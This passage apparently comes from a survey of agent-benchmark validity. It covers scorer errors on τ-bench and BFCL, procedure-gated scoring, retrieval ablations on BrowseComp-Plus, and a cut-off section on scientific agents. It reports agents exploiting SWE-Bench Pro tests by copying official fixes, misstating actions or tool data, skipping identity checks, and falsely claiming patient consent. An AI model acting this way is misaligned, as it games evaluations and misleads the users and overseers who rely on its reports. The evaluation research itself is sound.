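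Scorers make other errors on real runs. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 retail runs by Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The experts disagreed with 11 of the scorer's verdicts, eight of them fails and three of them passes. In one of those three passes, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without recording the returns.

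An outcome scorer also depends on the tools that change the final state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines a τ²-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. The tool's description requires the line to be active, but the check for this was disabled. The researchers constructed 1,120 runs that added data to a suspended line. The scorer gave all of them full marks, but failed them all once the tool enforced the rule. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so it may not have affected any published score.

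The original τ-bench offers four scaffolds. One uses the provider's function calling, and another adds worked examples. In the "act" scaffold, the model writes its actions as text, and in ReAct it writes a thought before each action. Zhang and colleagues ran three models once on the same 15 tasks with each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
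| Worked examples | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score shifted the most, falling by 0.267, from ten tasks solved with function calling to six with ReAct. Its rank also changed, from a tie with Sonnet in the act scaffold to last place in ReAct.

None of these shifts is statistically significant. A sign test counts only the tasks where the two results differ. For GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds, six such tasks favoured the better one and two favoured the worse one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. The corresponding figures are 38% for Sonnet and 45% for Haiku. Sonnet's score with function calling also rose from 0.733 to 0.867 when the researchers reran it without changing anything, a shift half as large as the biggest one between scaffolds. The direction of the effect has some support,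 because ReAct was worst for all three models and Yao, Shinn and colleagues also found in 2024 that function calling beat text-based scaffolds with the best models.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that τ-bench fails on decision ownership, because scores can change between scaffolds even if the model makes every decision in each. For example, the function-calling scaffold ends the run if the model writes a malformed call, while the ReAct scaffold lets it continue. To show that a τ-bench scaffold does the model's work, someone would have to move decisions between the scaffold and the model, as ComtradeBench did.

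### The audit of the Berkeley leaderboard

According to *APIGen* (2024), BFCL has one set of tests that compares the model's call with a specification and another that runs the call. Zhang and colleagues audited the comparison by preparing a correct call and four faulty ones for each of 400 questions. The faulty calls were one each with a changed value, invented content, the wrong function name and no arguments. The scorer accepted all 400 correct calls and rejected all 1,600 faulty ones.

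They call this a *specification scorer*. It checks that a call has the right function and acceptable arguments, but a call that passes could still fail when a real service runs it. They did not audit BFCL's scaffold.

Vaghasiya and colleagues were much more critical of BFCL. Their experts disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts on runs by MiniMax M2.7. The two results are compatible because the prepared calls test whether the scorer accepts the expected answer and rejects obvious errors, but not whether it accepts a correct answer its designers did not expect. The expert review also included multi-turn tasks, where the scorer compares the state of a simulated system with a stored one and can fail a run over punctuation or a detail irrelevant to the request.

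Pure form scorers seem uncommon among well-known benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena, and found only one form scorer, their own. Six mainly check outcomes, and BFCL checks a specification. ToolBench uses a language model to judge the run without a correct answer for comparison, so a convincing made-up answer could pass. The researchers ran prepared submissions through four of the scorers and classified the rest by reading their code.

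MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records, falls between these categories. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that when an agent submits a new entry, the benchmark returns a message that the entry has been saved, although nothing has changed, and then grades the entry from the agent's request. The scorer checks the medical content, so an invented entry would fail. The success rate on these tasks measures how often agents write the right request, but not whether they can update a record.

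### What each combination permits

Zhang and colleagues summarise an audit in a *validity card*, which marks each property of a benchmark as "pass", "fail" or "not probed". The card also gives the strongest claim the score can support.

| What the scorer checks | Who makes the decisions | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | The model | Capability of the model, if the runs can be reproduced | ComtradeBench after both repairs, on tasks short enough to re-enter |
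| The result | The scaffold, or unclear because scores shift between scaffolds | Performance of this model in this scaffold | τ-bench |
| A specification | Not probed | Compliance with the specification | BFCL's comparison tests |
| Form and self-reports | Either | Compliance with the reporting format | ComtradeBench as released |

An untested property never counts as passed, so the BFCL result can't support a claim about the model's ability to complete tasks, even though BFCL's scorer made no errors in the audit.

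A pass on the card means only that the scorer handled a few prepared submissions correctly. The expert reviews of τ²-bench and BFCL show that such a scorer can still misjudge a tenth or a fifth of real runs. The card also applies to a whole benchmark, so it can't identify which individual results are wrong.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, by Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), checks individual results instead. In October 2026, they examined 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. For each pass, they checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict when rerun, whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether five repeated runs gave similar scores. Only 19 of the 84 passes met all four conditions. Some of the other 65 may still be correct, because a correct result also fails if the grader can't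 be rerun or if the agent succeeds in only some of the repeats.

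## When following the procedure is part of the task

A scorer that checks the result can give full marks to unacceptable work. τ-bench does this when an agent changes an order correctly without asking the customer to confirm. Similarly, if a chemist invents a melting point that happens to be correct, no colleague who knew it was invented would use it. In work like this, following the procedure is part of the task, so a benchmark has good reason to score it.

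### The relevance test

Many procedural rules matter much less. An evaluator can include a rule in the score if an expert would reject a correct result on learning that the agent broke the rule to get it.

An expert might reject a correct result because the method could not support it, as with the invented melting point, which matched only by luck. An expert might also reject it because the agent had no authority to act as it did. Sending a refund to the correct account can still be a serious breach if the agent never checked who was asking for it. If neither objection applies, the rule the agent broke is only a convention. For example, nobody would reject Stuart McPherson's name because the agent found it with two searches instead of five.

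The method matters most when readers can't check the result without it. A temperature reading, for example, doesn't show whether anyone took the measurement, whereas a computer can verify a formal proof line by line, however the agent found it.

The answer also depends on what people want to conclude from the score. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited passing runs on five benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 exploited the test to pass 36 of 49 tasks from an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro. The most common exploit in the audit was finding the official fix in the project's version history. A maintainer might accept a copied fix because it works, but an evaluator testing whether the model can fix bugs itself would not. Later models exploited the test much less often, with Fable 5.1 doing so on 4 of 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none of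 96.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In March 2026, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how many successful τ-bench runs contained violations. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since overtaken by newer models, four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then judged every run from the full transcript, the company's policy and the task's expected result. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four integrity checks:

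- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions follow the company's rules.
- *Policy faithfulness*: the agent describes those rules correctly.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent's account of its actions matches what it did.
- *Data faithfulness*: the agent correctly reports the data its tools returned.

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The gated score multiplies all six by U, the benchmark's own reward:

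U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

One failed check therefore turns a success into a zero.

| Model | Domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
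| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Gating reversed the order of two models in retail, where Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the ordinary score but trailed it by 11 on the gated score. Gating also lowered consistency scores. GPT-5 succeeded in all four trials on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without violations on only 24%.

Some of the violations could have cost customers money or wasted their time. Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when its tool had returned 11 p.m. Mistral got consent for a $69 upgrade and charged $209. GPT-5's lookup showed that a customer claiming Gold membership was a regular member, but the model still described her as Gold when it transferred her to a human colleague. All three runs earned the full reward because the database ended in the expected state.

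Only some of these failures are procedural. The wrong departure time is an error in the result, which a more thorough outcome scorer could have caught. In the upgrade, the booking was correct but the customer had not agreed to the price, and detecting that requires a record of the conversation.

### AgentPex

In *Willful Disobedience* (March 2026), Sharma, Barke and Zorn found an even higher rate of violations. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and then to judge each run against them. They applied it to 424 runs on τ²-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude earned a perfect reward in 58 runs, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%).

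Many of the violations were minor. The instructions told agents not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule 449 times, which was 62% of its 723 recorded violations. GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only model that made changes to accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. On AgentPex's measure of workflow rules, o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 and Claude scored 59.2. Under the relevance test, o4-mini's seven skipped identity checks would count for more than all 449 of Claude's message violations, because no airline would undo a correct cancellation over how the agent grouped its messages.

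AgentPex can also mark an agent down for departing from a plan that the agent was never given. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but received 85 out of 100, partly because it didn't look up the bookings again afterwards. Looking again is sensible, since a cancellation can fail silently, but that step came from a plan that AgentPex's model had predicted for the task, not from the rules it had extracted.

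### Sorting the violations

The relevance test separates violations that these studies count together.

| Violation | Example | Would an expert reject an otherwise right result? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Changing an account without verifying identity | Yes |
| Invented fact or policy | Promising a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist | Yes, if anyone might rely on it |
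| Skipped check | Not looking up a booking after cancelling it | Only if nothing else confirms the result |
| Required tool not used | Adding two fares without the calculator | No, if the sum is right |
| Message format | Sending text and a tool call together | No |

Even violations of the same kind differ in severity. In one run, Kimi invented the 48-hour window. In another, it gave the rule that basic economy tickets cannot be changed but omitted an exception for cabin upgrades. Both counted against policy faithfulness, and either would reduce the gated score to zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate weights all violations equally and suggest weighting them by risk instead.

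Sharma and colleagues raise a related problem with the calculator rule, which Claude broke 11 times. A model may save time by doing a simple sum correctly without the calculator, but the instructions don't specify whether the rule is mandatory or only advice. The researchers recommend that developers state explicitly which rules are mandatory and which are advice. This would also let benchmark designers score only the mandatory rules.

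The headline figure of 83% shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often broke its instructions. It doesn't show how often an expert would have rejected its work. The other headline figure, 27% to 78%, is better evidence of unacceptable work because most of the checks concern false statements and disallowed actions, though it includes some minor cases.

### Language-model judges and benchmark faults

Both studies rely on language models to find violations. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 successful airline runs that their judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. False alarms therefore explain little of the result. But reviewing only flagged runs can't reveal violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 was the judge and also the model that came out best. The review would not have revealed any leniency towards its own runs, although leniency is unlikely to explain the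 whole gap between 27% and 78%.

There is less evidence that AgentPex's judge is accurate. Annotators checked 13 of its flagged evaluations and found no false alarms, but with so few checked, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. AgentPex may also penalise one mistake twice, because it can extract the same rule twice under different headings.

Judge models can miss many violations. *ContractEval* (2026) tested four of them on cases altered to contain procedural failures. Even the best judge with access to the record of the run missed 29% of these cases. One difficulty is that the record shows what the agent did but not which rules applied to that request.

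Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. It earned the full reward. Making the booking would have changed the database and reduced the reward to zero, even though the task's written criteria prohibited only cancelling or changing the original ticket.

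Mistral earned the full reward on the same task after agreeing to cancel the ticket and offering a $100 voucher, both against the policy. The conversation ended before it could do either, so the scorer gave the same mark to an agent that had refused correctly and one that was about to break the rules. The early ending also made the agents look inconsistent, because they had promised actions they had no chance to carry out. Cao and colleagues attribute 4 of Mistral's 14 execution failures to this fault in the simulator.

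### Rules checked by code

Code can replace the judge if the designers write the rules precisely enough. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) did this in November 2026 with 14 newer models and 47 simulated cases based on real patients. The agent has to arrange care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker, getting a prescription and ordering the walker. A run earns a *strict pass* only if it reaches every required outcome, has permission for each protected action, uses only facts it has confirmed and does nothing prohibited. A program checks these conditions as the agent acts.

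Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 53.9%, but their strict-pass rates were 52.5% and 46.1%. Claude's lead shrank from almost 28 points to about 6, which is too small to separate the two models on 47 cases.

Most of the permission failures concerned patients' consent, so they would count as relevant. In one run, a patient allowed Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, which he had not authorised it to contact. It gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number and said he had signed a consent for this.

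Runs that reached every outcome but broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for valid ones, so the agents were not saving effort by breaking rules. Lowering the reasoning setting of Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, reduced the share of runs that reached every outcome by 8.5 points but reduced strict passes by 27 points. To follow these rules, an agent has to keep track of which permission covers which organisation. This kind of compliance may therefore depend on reasoning ability much more than including a required heading does.

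Checking rules with code can still give wrong results. In BABA-Bench, a language model translates the agent's requests into actions before the program checks them, and Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy on the evaluated runs. Coded rules can also be too strict. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) applied coded security rules to agents on AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious instructions hidden in data can mislead agents. Of 71 successful runs that contained a forbidden action, 26 involved a change the user had asked for.

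### Method requirements in computer-use tests

Some tasks require a particular program or tool, and an outcome scorer may not detect that the agent used another. Dong, Ma and colleagues discuss this problem in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), a study of agents that operate websites and desktop software. They argue that a checker should test exactly what the task states. If it tests for one route when the task allows several, it rejects valid work. In their audit of 150 recorded failures, 16 were valid solutions that the checker had rejected.

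A checker that ignores a stated method makes the opposite error by giving credit for a skill the agent did not show. For example, a task might tell the agent to build a part with one workbench (a set of tools in a design program). If the agent builds an identical part with a different workbench, a scorer that looks only at the part would pass it. Dong and colleagues argue this point but could not measure how often it happens, because they audited only failures.

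*Gym-Anything* (2026) used an integrity checklist alongside the ordinary score. Among runs that scored above 75, the checklist flagged 21, of which 15 were real violations and 6 were false alarms. Flagged behaviour elsewhere in the study included calculating an answer without the required software and writing a psychology experiment without the required editor, PsychoPy Coder. In another case, the agent saw the correct values in its tool but wrote different ones in its report.

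An expert would reject the report with altered values whatever the benchmark was for. But if the experiment script runs correctly, a psychologist has little reason to care which editor the agent used. The editor does matter to someone testing whether agents can operate PsychoPy, so a designer who wants to measure that ability should check the method. A designer who wants to measure whether agents can produce a working experiment should drop the requirement.

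### Applying the test to research tasks

The order of *phases* matters if seeing later evidence could distort an earlier decision. For example, if an agent has to commit to a hypothesis before opening the test data but looks at the data first, an expert would reject the result because the data can no longer provide an independent test. Luo and colleagues also count it as a violation if an agent uses held-out data to get values it was supposed to derive. Requiring an agent to write a plan before its first search does not protect the evidence in this way. Neither does prescribing the order in which it writes a test and a patch, if independent tests confirm that the patch works.

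A checklist item is relevant if the result depends on that check. A historian could accept a bridge's opening date that an agent found in a reliable archive, even if the agent had not ticked a box marked "verified". But if the agent says it compared two archives when it opened only one, it has misrepresented the strength of its evidence. Agents in Smyth and colleagues' study did the same when they claimed to have reviewed every file but had left some unread. Even if the unread files contained no defects, readers would have had no basis for relying on the review.

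Counting an agent's tool calls is usually a poor substitute for looking at the evidence. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts a correct answer only if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. This can suit a business procedure in which each call performs a required check, although an agent could still skip the most important one. In research, the number of searches needed depends on the claim. One page may be enough to identify a headmaster, but a claim that no trial has ever tested a drug needs a wide search, because a single missed trial would make it false. Even then, an expert would want to know which databases and search terms the agent used, rather than how many calls it made.

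*Syntax* is rarely relevant unless the format carries part of the meaning. A stray comma in a tool call does not make a melting point less reliable, but a melting point of 80 without units could be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A rule that requires units therefore protects the result, while a rule that requires capital letters does not. SciMIF includes both kinds of constraint.

Once designers have decided which rules are relevant, they can make those a condition for passing and report compliance with the others separately. They should also publish the score for the result alone, as BABA-Bench does, because experts may disagree about which rules are relevant. If the scorer records each violation by type, readers who disagree can recalculate the score without rerunning the agents.

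## Separating search from reasoning with a fixed set of documents

Even a score that counts only correct results mixes several abilities. An agent that names the wrong head of a school may have searched badly, reasoned badly from the pages it found, or searched well but received poor results from the search engine.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, mixes all three. Its questions describe a fact through several indirect clues, so the answer is hard to find but easy to check. In a test for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people solved about 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, and they had to search for at least two hours before giving up. Agents usually answer these questions on the live web, through a commercial search service whose ranking method is secret. Pages and rankings change, so if two developers test a month apart, or use different services, the difference in their scores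 may come from the search results.

### A fixed collection of documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus* (August 2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced the live web with 100,195 saved documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Annotators then checked whether the pages were enough to answer the whole question, and searched for more if they were not. This left 830 questions with verified evidence.

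The researchers also added misleading near-matches. To find them, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and saved the pages that Google returned for those. For a question about a novelist who was born in a port and later became a pilot, the near-matches might include pages about other novelists born in ports. On average, each question has 76 near-matches and 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

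The agent's search tool returns five documents per query and shows the first 512 tokens of each. Since every model searches the same documents, researchers can change one part of the test at a time. Chen and colleagues changed the *retriever* (the software that ranks documents for a query), then the model's reasoning effort, and finally removed the need to search.

### Changing the retriever

The simpler retriever, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The stronger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that compares meanings, so it can match a passage that uses different words. Newer models have outperformed every model in the table.

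| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with stronger retriever | Searches per question with stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Changing the retriever raised these scores by 7 to 22 points with the same model, prompt and documents. It also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 and both Claude models with BM25 but trailed all three with the stronger retriever. By Miller's formula, it led GPT-4.1 by 2.4 standard errors with BM25 and trailed it by 3.0 with the stronger retriever, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. On the live web, a reader could not tell which of these models the search engine suited.

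### Changing the reasoning effort

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. The table gives their results with the stronger retriever.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Share of evidence documents found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
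| gpt-oss-120B, low | 24.9% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 37.6% | 43.5% | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |

A higher effort setting made the models both think longer and search more, so comparing settings can't separate the effects of reasoning and search. Comparing the two models is more informative. At medium effort, the larger model made fewer than half as many searches as the smaller one did at high effort and found less of the evidence, but it answered more questions correctly. It must have reasoned better from what it found or known more beforehand.

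### Supplying all the evidence

In *oracle retrieval*, the model receives all the evidence documents for a question and does not have to search. GPT-4.1 then scored 93.49%. Its result with the stronger retriever splits the 100 points into three parts:

100 = 35.42 + (93.49 − 35.42) + (100 − 93.49) = 35.42 + 58.07 + 6.51.

GPT-4.1 answered 35.42% of the questions correctly when it had to search and 93.49% when it was given the evidence. It got the other 6.51% wrong even with the evidence, although annotators confirmed that the documents were enough to answer them. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.36% to 83.25% with the evidence, leaving 16.75% wrong. Both models therefore lost far more points when they had to search (58.07 and 72.89) than they lost through bad reasoning from complete evidence.

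| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.58% | 3.49% | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Stronger retriever | 35.42% | 10.36% | 25.1 | 4.7 |
| Oracle retrieval | 93.49% | 83.25% | 10.2 | 2.9 |

The gap between the models falls from about 25 points to 10 when neither has to search. But the gap also narrows when both models score near zero, as they did with BM25, where it was only 11 points, and it has to narrow as both approach 100%. The 15-point drop is therefore not a reliable measure of how much search contributes to the gap.

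The last column avoids much of this problem by comparing odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. GPT-4.1's odds were 4.7 times Qwen's with either retriever and 2.9 times Qwen's with oracle retrieval. The gap between the models therefore narrows when they don't have to search, but by less in odds than in points. The remaining gap overstates the difference in reasoning, because in 50 of Qwen's errors (6% of the questions) the evidence was too long for the model to take in at once.

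The middle part of the split also measures more than search, because oracle retrieval gave the models the full evidence documents, while the search tool showed only the opening of each document. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, so the short previews may account for about 8 of its 58 points in this part. Qwen opened a document only about once every four questions, and its score rose from 10.4% to 11.7%.

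### Why Qwen rarely searched

Qwen3-32B averaged 0.94 searches per question, so it must have answered at least 6% of the questions without searching. The prompt required it to answer "by interacting with a search engine", and to reason and use the tool step by step, so skipping the search violated the instructions. Stopping after one search is less clearly a violation, because under the prompt the model "may" search multiple times but doesn't have to.

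Qwen also seems to have written poor queries. Its searches with the stronger retriever found 7.8% of the evidence documents, while a single search using the full question as the query found 14.5%. Some of this gap comes from questions on which Qwen never searched. With BM25, though, its own queries found more than the full question did, 3.1% against 1.2%.

A lack of suitable training is another possible cause. Search-R1-32B, a Qwen model trained to search, made only 1.7 searches per question and also scored 10.4%. It used a different prompt, the one from its training. Training a model to use a search tool evidently doesn't always teach it to keep searching. In *CAFE* (2026), search training raised a 7B Qwen model's score on the same benchmark from 4.4% to only 7.7%. A low search count may also reflect the model's settings, since the 20B gpt-oss model made 2 searches at one setting and 24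 at another.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen's main limitation is combining reasoning with use of the search tool. This conclusion fits the results but doesn't identify the cause. Four further tests on the same questions would help identify it.

| Change to Qwen's runs | What a large rise in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| The prompt explicitly requires more searches until the evidence covers every clue | Qwen could search, but the original prompt did not make it continue |
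| The scaffold rejects any answer before the tenth search | Qwen could search but stopped too early, even when told to continue |
| Qwen receives the search results from GPT-4.1's runs | Qwen's own queries were the weak point |
| Qwen gets further training on long searches for other questions | Qwen had not learned how to use the tool over many steps |

The third test is the most useful for separating search from reasoning. Unlike oracle retrieval, it would give Qwen the incomplete and partly misleading results that a real search produces. If Qwen still failed, it would have trouble using evidence as well as finding it. The second test alone could be misleading, because forced calls often find nothing useful. Checking the logs would also reveal whether some of Qwen's runs ended with a malformed tool call, which would be a syntax failure.

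### What oracle retrieval leaves out

A high oracle score shows that a model can answer from a small set of relevant documents. It does not show whether the model can choose queries, judge sources or decide when it has enough evidence.

Choosing queries is a large part of finding evidence. A single BM25 search with the full question finds 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, but GPT-5 found 62% over about 23 BM25 searches. Small changes to a query can also affect accuracy. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), accuracy rose by 3.25 points when the scaffold added the agent's current reasoning to each query.

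Agents also have to recognise useful evidence among the near-matches. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked four models on BrowseComp-Plus after a search had returned a supporting document. Evidence from the document appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. In some of the other cases, the document may have repeated what the model already knew.

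An agent that believes a false source may then stop too early. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark with misleading evidence, illustrates this with a theoretical agent that answers perfectly from clean documents and would correct itself on reading a refutation. After it meets a false claim, it has to continue through m further stages to reach the refutation, and at each stage it stops with probability s. The probability that it gives the false answer is

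1 − (1 − s)^m.

If the agent has a 10% chance of stopping at each of five stages, it gives the false answer 41% of the time. Oracle retrieval would supply the refutation at the start, so the same agent would get a perfect score. Real agents can also get stuck without encountering a false claim. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) tested seven agents and found that they tended to keep searching around their first piece of relevant evidence.

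### Answers from memory

Some correct answers involve little search because the model already knows or can guess them. When *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models four attempts at each question without tools, they answered 20% to 45% of the questions correctly at least once. The researchers then removed every supporting document from BrowseComp-Plus and had the models search what remained. The models' average fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2%, so fruitless searching led them away from answers they could have given from memory. Part of this fall may reflect good judgement, since a careful researcher would not submit a guess after finding no support for it.

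To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before its creation. All 11 models scored below 2% without tools. With live web search they scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets about equally hard. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. A score on older questions is therefore easier to interpret alongside the same model's score without tools.

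### Larger collections

A hundred thousand documents are far fewer than a real search engine covers, and the researchers gathered them specifically for these questions. Several groups built harder versions in 2026. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has 232 BrowseComp questions and 25,587,229 Wikipedia documents. It measures whether the agent finds a page that supports the answer, not whether it answers the question correctly.

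The paper's own system, SIRA, writes keyword queries using Wikipedia's categories and does not base later queries on the pages it finds. With Claude Opus 4.6, it had a correct page among its first ten results on 15.3% of questions, compared with 4.7% for an agent that could search through Perplexity for up to 100 turns. With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 100 pages, however, the Perplexity agent scored 31.5% and SIRA scored 18.5%.

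SIRA's success may depend heavily on memory. SIRA prompts the model to solve the puzzle privately as far as possible before it searches. In one example, about a video game, the model's first search for pages already included the correct game's name.

In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 553 million documents that other researchers had assembled for training language models. They adapted 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions to it, along with questions from three other benchmarks. On the 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% without tools and 85.0% with search. Across all four benchmarks, it missed 34 questions with search, and it answered 32 of them correctly when given the evidence. Because the team retried only the failed questions, the model might have answered some of those 32 correctly on a second attempt without being given the evidence.

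Unlike Qwen3-32B, the small open models in this study searched readily. Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 50 tool calls on the 80 questions, compared with 21.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored only 16.3%. Despite searching more, it found support for only 31% of the facts needed, compared with 75.5% for Sol.

### Direct access to the files

An agent can also search the document files directly with command-line tools instead of a retriever, for example by listing every line that contains both a surname and a year. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, found that this method, called *direct corpus interaction*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 69.0% to 80.0% and cut the cost by 29%. The file-searching agent ran in Claude Code, while the agent with a retriever ran in the benchmark's standard scaffold, so part of the gain may come from the change of scaffold.

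The benefit did not come mainly from finding more documents. On 176 questions, only the file-searching agent was correct. The agent with the retriever had found at least one document containing the answer on 142 of these, and all of them on 59. A simple comparison with oracle retrieval would make those 59 failures look like search failures, but the agent had failed to use documents it had found.

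Direct access works less well as the collection grows. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled the number of tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) combines the two methods by using a retriever to select a smaller set of documents for the agent to explore with command-line tools.

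### The best current results

Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 at 90.8% on BrowseComp, using the live web and a budget of 10 million tokens. The best results on the fixed collections come from *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold that retrieves long passages but shows the agent only the most relevant part of each. The table gives its accuracy with two models in November 2026. The Wikipedia collection is a smaller one that the researchers rebuilt, and the last row uses an earlier release of the adapted questions in *CMASS*.

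| Collection | Questions | Documents | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6.1 million | 51.3% | 34.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus on the 553-million-document collection | 57 | 553 million | 68.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-5.4 now scores higher on BrowseComp-Plus when it has to search for evidence than GPT-4.1 did when given all of it. The benchmark has little room left to separate the strongest models, while models' scores still differ widely on the larger collections. Those differences can't be attributed to collection size alone, because the questions differ too.

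Qwen3.8-27B averaged only 5.1 search calls on BrowseComp-Plus, so a low count does not always mean poor search. But one call in this scaffold can contain several queries, which makes the figure hard to compare with Qwen3-32B's 0.94.

The scaffold still affects scores when the documents are fixed. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds that searched the same index of BrowseComp-Plus, and it scored 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. The scaffolds differed in how they ranked passages and how much text they returned. A 10-point difference between two models on this benchmark could therefore come entirely from how their scaffolds present the same documents.

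## Estimating reasoning ability and checking scores against research work

A fixed document collection separates search from reasoning by changing the task. Evaluators can also leave the task unchanged, test the model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, and measure how well those results predict its success as an agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) did this with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains.

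In four of the domains, the agent has to follow a known route to the answer. It runs molecular simulations, builds models of molecules on surfaces, trains a machine-learning model or operates an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from spectra, the layout of a hidden resistor network, or which ions a solution contains. The eighth domain, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between. Most domains come in several *scopes*, from narrow to broad. The ion task starts with three to five candidate ions and ends with 15 or more, and the agent has only a limited volume of the solution to test.

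The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken, in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its tool calls as text, while the tool-calling scaffold uses the provider's function calling. The rest of the set-up was identical.

### Item response theory

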